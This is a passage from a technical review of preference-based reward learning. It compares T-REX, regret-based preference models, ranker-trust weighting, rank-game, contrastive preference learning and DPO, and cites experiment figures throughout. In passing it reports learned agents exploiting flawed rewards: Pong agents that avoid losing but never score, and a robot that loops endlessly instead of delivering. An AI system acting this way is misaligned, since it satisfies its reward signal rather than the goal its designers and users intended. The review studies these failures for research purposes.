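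Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot reward models mainly lack examples of bad behaviour. They compared three models' rankings of real robot videos with human rankings. The models' rankings matched people's on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. Showing one model videos of failures improved its agreement with people by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. Adding low scores for the moments of failure improved agreement by about 10 per cent even on the hardest tasks, while written descriptions of failures did little. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy doubt that uncertainty estimates could replace such data, because there is no way to measure how often a model given only successes would approve a failure. But they measured agreement with rankings and did not train policies on the improved rewards, and the model that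 rewarded opening the wrong drawer had already been trained on recordings of failures.

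## Experiments with people who compare trajectories

Most of the rankings so far came from a known score or from a program that imitated a ranker. People may fail to spot the better trajectory, and they may judge trajectories by something other than the rewards within them.

### Crowdworkers and Atari games

Brown and colleagues repeated their Atari experiments with human labels in place of the true ranking. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw two of the 12 demonstrations side by side with a short description of the game's goal. They chose the better performance or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six labels for each pair and used the most common answer. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

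| Game | Labels matching the true order | Best demonstration | Policy from human labels | Policy from true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 0 | 587 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 3 | 0 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 76% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |

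Brown and colleagues report accuracies of 63 to 88 per cent, but this range excludes their own figure for Enduro. The policies trained on people's comparisons beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, while those trained on the true ranking did so in seven. Each score is again the best of three training runs.

In seven games, the workers made more errors than the 15 per cent that T-REX had tolerated on Hopper. But the accuracy of the labels was a poor predictor of how good the policy would be. The Beam Rider labels were barely better than guesses and still gave a good policy, while the Pong labels were 80 per cent correct and gave a bad one. An agent with a constant reward also does well in Beam Rider and Q\*bert, so success in those games is weak evidence that the labels helped. Breakout gives better evidence, because the agent trained on human labels scored 253 points there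 and the constant-reward agent scored only 69. Enduro shows how much bad labels can hurt, since training on the true ranking led to 587 points and training on the human labels led to none.

Voting should have removed most independent mistakes. If each of six workers is right 70 per cent of the time, a clear majority is right 91 per cent of the time. The 63 per cent accuracy in Beam Rider could mean that each worker was right only 55 per cent of the time, or that workers shared a mistaken idea of good play, which more votes would not correct. Brown and colleagues regard these accuracies as a worst case because the workers had not given the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random.

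### What people prefer in a delivery game

Agreement with a score doesn't show how people reach their judgements. Knox and colleagues studied this by teaching people a reward function and checking which preference model best predicted their choices.

Participants watched a van on a map of 10 by 10 squares. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the trip. Participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts, practised on simple maps and drove the van twice on the map used in the study. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, answering left, right, "same" or "can't tell". On this map, people could easily recognise bad driving but had trouble finding the best route from most squares. The researchers wanted this difficulty because it violates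 the regret model's assumption that people always recognise optimal decisions.

The researchers recruited 143 people, then removed 58 who did poorly on a test of whether they understood the game and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. The data therefore come from attentive people who understood the reward, and exclude nearly two thirds of those who took part.

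Moves on this map are deterministic, so the regret model scores a segment by its partial return plus the value of the state where it ends, minus the value of the state where it starts. A segment in which the van drives three squares towards the destination has a partial return of −3, and so does one in which it drives three squares away. If each move changes the remaining distance by one square, the regret model scores the first segment 0 and the second −6.

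The researchers also fitted a model with a free weight on each of the three quantities. They measured each model's average loss on choices they had held out from fitting.

| Model | Weight on start value | Weight on partial return | Weight on end value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Free weights (rescaled) | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

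Regret predicts the choices better than partial return does. It achieves 83 per cent of the free model's improvement over a coin toss, and partial return achieves half. But none of the models predicts individual choices well, partly because none can achieve a loss below 0.693 on a "same" answer. Regret's loss of 0.573 corresponds to a typical probability of 56 per cent for the answer the person gave, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the models.

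A second test did not rely on either model. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a segment. It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary training data, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree.

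### From choices to policies

Knox and colleagues then fitted rewards, each a weighted sum of six features, to the human choices under each model and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always gave a near-optimal policy. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. They also tried the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward. The models did about equally well on these maps for four of the seven training set sizes, and the regret model did better for the other three. The gaps were largest with about 90 and 360 preferences, where the partial return model failed about twice as often.

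A much larger difference arose because the first round of data left the constant in the reward undetermined under partial return. That round contained no pairs in which one segment ended the trip earlier than the other, and the constant could not be learned without them. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, the partial-return policy scored −12.7 and the regret policy 0.999. The researchers collected a second round of labels to help the partial-return model, and pairs that ended at different times were enough to fix the problem. Describing people more accurately had a smaller benefit, mainly reducing the number of labels needed.

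### How regret brings planning back

Fitting the regret model exactly would again require running a planner inside the training loop, as in standard IRL. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this parallel and hope that the techniques that made IRL faster will help here too.

Their approximation does the planning in advance. For a fixed policy, the *successor features* of a state are the average totals of each reward feature that the policy collects from that state onward. If the reward is linear, multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the policy's value. The learner prepares a library of policies with their successor features and takes the highest value in the library as its estimate of the optimal value.

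For the delivery robot, the library could contain a pavement route, with three pavement squares and one door, and a lawn route, with one lawn square and one door. Under weights of −1 for pavement, −4 for lawn and 10 for the door, the two routes are worth 7 and 6, so the estimate is 7. If the learner changes the pavement weight to −2, it only has to redo the multiplication to find that the routes are now worth 4 and 6 and the estimate is 6.

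On the van's map, Knox and colleagues built the library by drawing random rewards and solving the task for each, until 300 draws in a row had produced no new policy. This gave 70 policies and took at least 370 runs of the planner. They removed any policy that was optimal under the true reward, since a real user would not have one. The estimated optimal value is never higher than the true one, and it may be much too low if the library contains no suitable policy. The fit was slower than with partial return, and its loss spiked repeatedly during training, so they kept the weights with the lowest loss. The method is practical on a map of 100 squares, but it would be much harder to apply to a robot that learns from camera images.

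### Learning the advantage by mistake

Most practitioners avoid this work by assuming partial return. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, mistakenly fitting partial return to labels generated by regret gave better policies than the reverse mistake, fitting regret to labels generated by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

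Training gives each step a number *g* so that the sums over the two segments predict the choice. If people choose by partial return, the reward is a *g* that fits. If they choose by regret, then minus the regret of each step fits instead. This quantity is the optimal advantage, *A*\*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*), which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other. In a deterministic task, *Q*\* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

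$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This is the true reward after potential shaping, with the optimal value function as the potential. For the delivery robot without discounting, the optimal value is 7 at the depot and 10 on the lawn, so driving onto the lawn scores −4 + 10 − 7 = −1. The classifier learns a score of 0 for every other step on either route, including driving on the pavement and reaching the door, but a robot that maximises these scores still takes the pavement.

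The same holds in any task if the scores are exact. No score is above zero, so no policy can earn a positive return. A policy that always takes actions with score zero earns zero, so it is optimal, and those actions are exactly the ones that are optimal under the true reward. This is true for any discount factor. The agent doesn't need a planner, because it can take the highest-scoring action in each state. Some methods use this idea to learn a policy directly from choices. If someone does run a planner, the shaping makes planning easier. In simulated grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed less experience with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward.

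The learned function can lead the robot to the worse route when the environment changes. Suppose building work lengthens the pavement route from three squares to eight. The pavement route is now worth 2, and the lawn route is still worth 6. If the learned function scores the new pavement squares 0 like the old ones, the robot will still avoid the lawn, because the advantage reflects the ranker's knowledge of the old map. The true reward would have led the robot across the lawn.

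Errors in the fit can also matter. Comparisons of equal-length segments again leave a constant undetermined, so the best score in each state may not be zero. Knox and colleagues trace the effect to loops, segments that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, an agent will circle forever if it can complete a loop with a positive total score, and will try to finish if every loop has a negative total.

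The state values cancel around a loop, so the exact advantages add up to the loop's true total reward. If the robot drives back and forth between two pavement squares, it loses 2 on each round trip. Adding more than 1 to every score gives the round trip a positive total, so the robot keeps driving back and forth and never delivers the parcel.

The researchers compared planning on the learned scores with taking the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of these fitted the hypothesis that the best loop's total score determines which approach does better. The remedy is again to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with a score of zero for each extra step. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

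All the labels in that work were synthetic and followed regret. The 50 people in the van study followed neither model exactly. Their weights amount to partial return, plus 0.53 times the change in state value, plus 0.41 times the value of the final state. The change in state value is potential shaping and does no harm. The final-state term rewards a segment for ending somewhere promising, which is the bias that Marklund and colleagues showed can keep an agent on a stepping stone. The van study could hardly have revealed this problem, because a reward with six weights can't store a separate value for each of 100 squares. A neural network that sees the van's position could learn the bias.

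### Teaching people how to rank

Researchers can also try to change how people rank trajectories instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes five experiments, most of them with the van game. In the first, people saw each segment's partial return or regret beside it but weren't told to use the number. In the second, people were taught to calculate one of the two. In the third, people were given the same lessons but then stated their preferences in a spaceship game with a different reward.

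The fourth experiment changed only the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group judged which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third judged which reflected better decision-making. The fifth repeated this with tunnels that send the van to a random place, and added a third preference model, change in expected return. This model equals regret when outcomes are certain, but otherwise it scores a segment higher if it had good luck.

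| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Shift in choices towards the model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39, 42 | Significant | Better |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | Significant | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Significant | Worse |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | Significant | Better |
| Training in another game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Significant | Better |
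| | Regret | 10, 10 | None | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Small, significant | Better |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | Small, not significant | Better |
| Changing the question, random tunnels | Expected return | 10, 10 | Small, not significant | Better |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | Small, not significant | Mixed |

Showing people the number works, but it requires the true reward, which nobody has in practice. Training had a clear effect within the same game. Among people trained to use regret, the effect disappeared in the new game, and the paper suggests that the calculation tired them out. They reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return.

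In the new game, untrained people's choices fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained towards partial return fitted the partial return model. This supports the earlier finding about how people naturally choose. Training people towards partial return made their choices fit that model better but made the learned reward worse, which the paper attributes to the model's identifiability problems. A closer fit is therefore not enough if the model leaves the reward undetermined.

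The evidence for the easier interventions is weak. The significance tests compare individual labels, but about 500 labels from ten people are not 500 independent observations. The conclusions about the learned rewards come from comparing performance curves by eye. In the tunnel game, a question worded to favour expected return significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

A more basic objection is that such training may distort what people want. The paper's answer is that training changes how people express a reward, not the reward itself. This is plausible in the experiments, because the participants had learned the reward beforehand and their own wishes had little effect on their labels. Outside the experiments, a person might dislike a robot's route because it frightens the dog. If a trainer has taught her to count only distance and damage, her labels will no longer show this.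 Asking her about good decision-making is also risky, because she may judge how skilful the route looks rather than whether she likes it.

However, no wording is neutral. The paper cites findings that people change their answers when they believe the answers will train a system, so labels collected without any training also depend on the interface. Experiments in which people bring their own goals and later judge the resulting behaviour would test the objection better.

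The paper also proposes deliberately collecting labels under two models, partial return and regret. In a lottery, for example, partial-return labels would show that winning is better than losing, while regret labels would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Unreliable and reversed rankers

The crowdworker study dealt with unreliable people by voting, and the van study excluded them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, from January 2026, learns how far to trust each ranker while it fits the reward. The trust value is positive for a ranker who tends to be right, near zero for one whose labels are close to random, and negative for one who is usually wrong. The method reverses the labels of a reliably wrong ranker, so they are still useful. Rankers don't need to label the same pairs, whereas voting requires repeated labels.

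The labels don't determine the reward's sign, so it depends on the starting point. The method starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every ranker, which makes the first step an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If three rankers are reliable and one ranks pairs in reverse, the reversed labels cancel those of one reliable ranker, and the labels from the other two move the reward in the right direction. The method then raises its trust in rankers who agree with the reward and lowers it for those who don't.

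| Simulated rankers | Correct sign, starting from zero | Correct sign, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

These figures come from 200 runs of each mixture. In a larger test with ten rankers, the method found the right sign about 99 per cent of the time when reliable rankers outnumbered reversed ones. It failed when most rankers were reversed, and rankers who answered at random made little difference. A weakly reversed ranker got a smaller negative trust value, and one who reversed labels some of the time got a value near zero or slightly above it. In four simulated robot tasks, each with four rankers, the method learned good policies when most rankers were reliable. Treating all rankers equally failed in these cases.

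All of these rankers were programs with a fixed reliability, and people make other kinds of errors. The 35 participants who chose to hit a sheep had passed the comprehension test, so occasional carelessness is a more likely explanation than consistent reversal. If most rankers share a misconception, the method will assign them positive trust and reverse the labels of the few who are right. It also can't distinguish a confused ranker from one who wants the opposite of what the others want. Someone who prefers a slow, cautious robot among colleagues who prefer a fast one would receive negative trust, and the method would count her labels as evidence for speed.

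## Comparisons with methods that keep a planner or drop it further

Even a perfectly reliable ranker can judge only the trajectories she sees. T-REX fixes those trajectories in advance, whereas standard IRL adds new ones by running its planner after each revision of the reward. Other methods drop the planner entirely, including the final run that T-REX keeps.

### What the loop adds to the gradient

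For a linear reward, IRL and pair classification both move the weights along a difference in feature totals. IRL subtracts the totals of a policy trained on the current weights from the demonstrator's, so the subtracted term changes with the weights, while in pair classification that term always comes from the same recordings. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL as a game in which one player generates trajectories that score well under the current reward and the other picks a new reward that separates them from the expert's. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a version for environments with chance events, relies on the same contrast between generated and expert trajectories. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

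In the example with three ranked trajectories, a mildly regularised fit gave weights of about (1.72, −0.57) for progress and collisions. A new behaviour, (8, 10), then scored 8.1, while the best trajectory, C = (5, 2), scored 7.5. Suppose IRL starts from these weights with C as its demonstration. If its planner returns the new behaviour, the feature difference (C minus the new behaviour) is (−3, −8), and a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to (1.42, −1.37). The new behaviour now scores −2.3 and C scores 4.4. The pairwise loss can't make this correction because none of its pairs contains the new behaviour.

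The planner also limits corrections to behaviours that are possible in the environment. If no sequence of actions could produce (8, 10), the planner would never return it, and its score wouldn't matter. A pairwise classifier has no information about which behaviours are possible.

But IRL assumes that the demonstration is better than whatever the planner finds. Suppose the planner finds (6, 1), which has more progress and fewer collisions than C. With true weights of (1, −1), (6, 1) is worth 5 and C is worth 3. The IRL update is proportional to (−1, 1), so it wrongly lowers the progress weight and raises the collision weight. A person who compared (6, 1) with C would have given the correct label.

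### Labels gathered while the policy trains

Christiano and colleagues get such labels by asking people throughout training. The first comparisons use clips from an untrained policy, and they collect new ones at a rate inversely proportional to training time. The policy and the reward change together in a single training run, so the method does not solve a complete planning problem each time the reward changes.

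Christiano and colleagues tested whether the later labels matter by collecting all the labels at the start. They used simulated rankers, with 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. This version did poorly. The reward captured only part of the true objective, and maximising it sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be collected during reinforcement learning instead of beforehand.

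T-REX had a similar problem in Pong, where its reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. Yet it beat the best demonstration in most other Atari games without any later labels. The early clips in Christiano's test came from a policy that had barely begun to learn, whereas T-REX's demonstrations ranged from poor to fairly good. Christiano's test is therefore strong evidence against ranking only clips from a barely trained policy, but weaker evidence against ranking varied demonstrations. Tien and colleagues found that misidentified rewards persisted through 50 rounds of new comparisons, so later labels aren't a complete remedy.

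Online labels have a clearer advantage when no existing recording resembles the goal. Christiano and colleagues taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. A rater comparing a fixed set of ordinary hops would have had no backflip attempts to prefer. Online labeling does require human time during training. The researchers estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 and the computing about $25, so at those prices the labels were a larger expense than the planner.

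### A ranking loss inside the loop

Rank-game, the method introduced in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022), trains a policy to maximise a reward while fitting that reward to ranked behaviours. The rankings place the expert above the current policy, changing as the policy does, and can also include fixed rankings of other trajectories. The method reduces to T-REX when it uses only fixed rankings and a Bradley–Terry loss, and to methods such as GAIL when it uses only the ranking of expert above policy and a loss that maximises the gap between them.

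Rank-game replaces the logistic loss with a regression. For each ranked pair, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{worse}}\big[r(s,a)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{better}}\big[(r(s,a)-k)^2\big]$$

Pulling the reward towards 0 in states the worse behaviour visits and towards *k* in states the better one visits fixes the reward's scale, which the logistic loss leaves open. But it also imposes reward differences that the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose behaviours A, B and C rank from worst to best and visit different states. B is the better behaviour in one pair and the worse in another, so with equal weight on all pairs, its states get a reward of *k*/2, whether B is nearly as good as C or nearly as bad as A.

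Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the expert and the final policy. If both the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and *R*, it is

$$\frac{4R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\pi + 4R\sqrt{\epsilon_r}}{k}}$$

where ε<sub>π</sub> is the planner's error and the ranking loss on new data is at most 2*R*²ε<sub>r</sub>. With a perfect planner, *R* = *k* = 1 and γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.0002 gives a bound of 80 points, when no return can exceed 100. Reducing the bound to 8 points requires a loss of 0.00000002. The theorem shows that the gap shrinks as the errors do, but it promises little at realistic error levels.

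In experiments on a simulated humanoid, two versions of rank-game learned from one expert recording that contained no actions. They reached 94 and 97 per cent of the expert's score, while the best competing method reached 78 per cent. Both versions added rankings by interpolating between trajectories, without asking anyone for preferences.

On two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen with a robot hand, rank-game failed without outside preferences. It succeeded after the researchers added ten trajectories from another agent's training, ranked by the true reward. T-REX also had preferences that included the expert, but it did not come close to the expert's performance. Rankings therefore worked better inside rank-game's loop than in T-REX, but the two methods use different losses as well as different training schedules, so the comparison does not isolate the planner's contribution.

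How long the game keeps old counterexamples also affects how quickly it adapts. One version fits the reward only to the current policy, and the other fits it to every policy so far. When the researchers made Hopper's expert hop backwards instead of forwards, the first version adapted faster because the second had to unlearn old rankings. When they made the robot 20 per cent heavier, the second adapted faster. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that neither version produced robust rewards that could be reused, although reuse is one of the main reasons for learning a reward.

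### Making each run of the planner cheaper

Swamy and colleagues keep the loop but reduce the work in each round. They prove that the number of interactions standard IRL needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, because the planner may have to explore everywhere. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a branching tree in which only the left-most path has a high reward. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 paths to try.

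The demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, so the learner can start from those states. In the tree, it can begin at the last branching point on the expert's path, try both actions, then move back one step and repeat. This takes 40 trials. Swamy and colleagues prove that with such expert resets, the number of interactions per round grows polynomially, at most in proportion to the cube of the task's length and the square of the number of actions.

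The drawback is that a learner trained only from the expert's states may do badly after an early error takes it to other states. For an average error of ε per step over *T* steps, the upper bound on the gap to the expert grows as ε*T*² with expert resets and as ε*T* with ordinary IRL. At ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, these terms are 10 points and 0.1 points.

The FILTER method mixes expert resets with ordinary starts. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found good policies much faster than a strong IRL baseline in four of five environments. Resetting half the time worked best for robots learning to move, and resetting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

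Resets are easy in most simulators but often impractical on a real robot. *The Virtues of Pessimism* discusses an alternative that adds the expert's trajectories to the learner's stored experience and labels them with high rewards.

T-REX reduces the number of planner runs to one, but that run has the same exponential worst case. Resetting the learner to states in the best-ranked trajectories could help here as well. Swamy and colleagues conjecture that their guarantees still hold when suboptimal data is added to the expert's states, as long as the expert's data still determines the reward. But T-REX may have no expert data, and a mediocre trajectory provides no starting states in the parts of the task that it never reached.

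### Classifying actions instead of trajectories

A planner-free method doesn't need rankings if it has good demonstrations. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. For a linear reward, the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the expert is

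$$Q^E_w(s,a) = w \cdot \mu(s,a)$$

where μ(*s*, *a*) is the discounted feature total to expect. The classifier uses this value as its score and adjusts *w* until the expert's action scores highest. The resulting weights define a reward. Computing μ means evaluating one known policy, which is much easier than searching for the best policy under each new reward.

From its depot, the delivery robot can reach the door by crossing three pavement squares or one lawn square. Without discounting, a classifier that predicts the pavement must give three pavement squares a higher total reward than one lawn square, which is the same constraint as ranking the pavement trip above the lawn trip. The demonstrator's choice replaces the label, but someone has to supply the consequences of the action not taken.

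A simulator can supply the feature totals for actions the expert did not take, as can recordings in which someone tries those actions. If neither is available, Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action only delays the expert's behaviour by one step, so the wrong action's feature totals are γ times the expert's. The difference between the right action and a wrong one is (1 − γ) times the expert's totals. With features that mark which kind of state the agent is in, this gives positive weight to states the expert visits and none to the others. The robot would learn that the pavement is good but not how bad the lawn is.

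This crude assumption worked well in a driving simulator with 729 features. With about 100 recorded steps, the method matched a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm that ran for 70 rounds with full knowledge of the environment, and it was about 100 times faster. An ordinary action classifier did worse with 400 steps than the structured classifier did with about ten.

If the classifier makes few mistakes and the feature totals are accurate, the expert is guaranteed to be nearly optimal under the learned reward. An all-zero reward doesn't meet the first condition because the classifier could then only guess. But the theorem doesn't bound how well a new policy performs under the true reward, and the method treats the expert's habits as correct, as maximum-entropy IRL does. A later variant, *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues,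 2013), first fits a classifier to the expert's actions and then obtains the reward by regression.

### Whether the reward is worth estimating

A classifier that can predict the expert's actions is already a policy. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether estimating a reward improves on it. In theory, it did not seem to, because the bound for structured classification contains error terms that the bound for plain classification lacks.

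Their experiments on randomly generated decision processes gave a different result. Plain classification did well when every state and action had its own random reward, but structured classification could do much better when rewards were sparse or depended only on the state. The immediate reward is then a poor guide to which action is best, so a method that accounts for later consequences has an advantage. This advantage was clearer when the researchers changed the environment after training, because a planner can use the reward to find a new policy instead of relying on a fixed one.

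### One classifier and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers a reward from the probabilities of all the actions, including the rare ones. It assumes the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's long-run value. A classifier estimates these probabilities, and their logarithms form a reward that explains the behaviour. This reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping, so it is enough to compare policies in the same environment.

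Finding the particular reward needed for a changed environment takes one more piece of information, such as the reward *g*(*s*) of a reference action *a*<sub>0</sub>, which might be doing nothing. The method then solves

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a_0)\big]$$

and sets the reward to

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0) + g(s)$$

The first equation has no maximum over actions, because it evaluates a policy that always takes the reference action. Repeated regression on recorded transitions can solve it without a planner.

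The calculation is simple for a single choice between complete deliveries. If the robot takes the pavement 73 per cent of the time, the log-probabilities are −0.31 for the pavement and −1.31 for the lawn. They differ by 1, so if the pavement trip is known to be worth 7, the lawn trip must be worth 6.

The method needs recorded transitions, a known reference reward, a known level of randomness in the agent's choices, and data that cover what the reference policy would do. Its error bound grows as the smallest action probability falls. If that probability is one in 10,000, the part of the bound due to classifier errors is multiplied by 100. This makes nearly perfect experts hard to learn from. Like nearly perfect rankers, they make few of the mistakes that are used to infer the sizes of rewards.

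In a simulation with 40 actions, the mean squared error of the reward stayed below 0.5, while the error of an earlier method that depended on observing the reference action exceeded 4. In one set of comparisons, the action probabilities came from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy in a loop. Another test, with 20 actions, used behavioural cloning instead and gave an error of 0.44, which fell to 0.21 with 5,000 extra trajectories that recorded outcomes. So the approach also works without a planner in the first step. The experiments don't include a method that learns from rankings.

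### Learning the policy directly from preferences

Contrastive preference learning drops both the reward model and the final planner. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, in which people favour the segment with the higher total advantage. If the optimal policy is the one that maximises reward plus α times its own randomness, each action's advantage equals α log π(*a* | *s*). Substituting this into the preference model gives

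$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

The classifier's parameters are now the policy's parameters. For the robot at the depot with α = 1, the pavement step has an advantage 1 point higher than the lawn step. A ranker prefers the pavement step 73 per cent of the time, and the fitted policy takes it just as often.

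The method of Hejna and colleagues also determines the constant that equal-length comparisons leave open, because action probabilities must add up to 1. They prove that the method recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited labels from a ranker who follows the regret model. Such a ranker has in effect done the planning by recognising which actions lead to good outcomes.

With limited data, very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose a state has three actions and the labels compare only the first two. Policies with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) have the same ratio between the compared actions, and so the same loss, although the second policy nearly always takes an action that nobody has judged. In practice the method needs an extra term that keeps the policy close to the data. On simulated manipulation tasks with image inputs, it matched methods that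 use reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and used a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it beat them on five of six tasks.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies a similar substitution to language models. Standard training maximises the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) of response *y* to prompt *x*, minus β times a penalty for departing from a reference model. The optimal policy satisfies

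$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the normalizer *Z*(*x*) sums over every possible response to the prompt *x*, like the sum that makes planning necessary in maximum-entropy IRL. When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the *Z*(*x*) term is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. DPO therefore fits the policy with a logistic loss on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, where each ratio is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

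The cancellation is harder to rely on when chance affects the outcome. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the theory of DPO covers only single decisions and tasks with deterministic transitions. If a ranker prefers a trajectory in which someone wins a lottery, raising the probability of its actions makes buying tickets more likely, even if tickets are a bad bet. Their method fits the policy's action probabilities to the comparisons without assuming that an underlying reward produced those comparisons, though the proof that it finds the right policy does assume that people compare actions by expected long-run value instead of by lucky outcomes. In a grid world with random transitions and partly synthetic preferences, the method did better than methods with a reward model. It also matched or beat standard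 reinforcement learning on six control tasks, but there it generated the preferences from values learned with the true reward, so those results are not evidence that preferences can replace a reward.

### When a separate reward model still helps

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method, which fits a reward and then trains a policy. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the result depends on what each model can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy, the two methods do equally well. If only the reward model is adequate, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, because it can search for the best policy that the policy model can represent. Collecting new comparisons during DPO doesn't always close this gap. If only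 the policy model is adequate, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method, because a poor reward model loses information. If both are inadequate, either method can do better.

The two-stage method may also have an advantage when data is limited. Suppose the true reward depends on only *k* of *d* features. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which DPO's error after *n* comparisons is at least proportional to *d*/*n*, while a reward model trained to rely on few features has an error of about *k* log *d*/*n*. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the reward model's error is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants. A more practical version of the estimator has a weaker guarantee of √(*k* log *d*/*n*). With the same features and 10,000 comparisons, that is about 0.1, compared with 1 for DPO. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because a reward that depends on few features may correspond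 to a policy with many relevant parameters.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for preferences that depart slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. If the departure has size *m*, DPO's loss is at least proportional to *m*, and the two-stage method's is at most proportional to *m*². At *m* = 0.08, these terms are 0.08 and about 0.006, ignoring constants. The result requires a sufficiently large reward model, so it doesn't contradict the case in which Shi and colleagues favour DPO. For departures below about 0.02, sampling error may matter more than either term.

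The two-stage method is most useful when the reward is simpler than the policy, or when the environment will change and require new planning. Neither result shows that it is better in general.

### Sampling many rewards

A fixed reward also makes it practical to measure the reward's uncertainty. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over reward weights and multiplies it by the probability of the labels given those weights. A sampler draws from the resulting distribution by proposing small changes to the weights and accepting or rejecting each one according to how well it fits the data. Evaluating a proposal against rankings requires only the pairwise loss, instead of the planner that demonstrations would require.

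Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and others introduced in 2020, can test many proposed rewards without running a planner for each one. According to Sikchi and colleagues' classification, it uses the same ranked data and Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX but a linear reward. The features of each trajectory can therefore be summed once in advance, and testing a proposed reward on 66 pairs with 64 features takes about 4,200 multiplications. A hundred thousand proposals take about 420 million, which a laptop can do in seconds. A method that plans for each proposal would have to run the planner a hundred thousand times.

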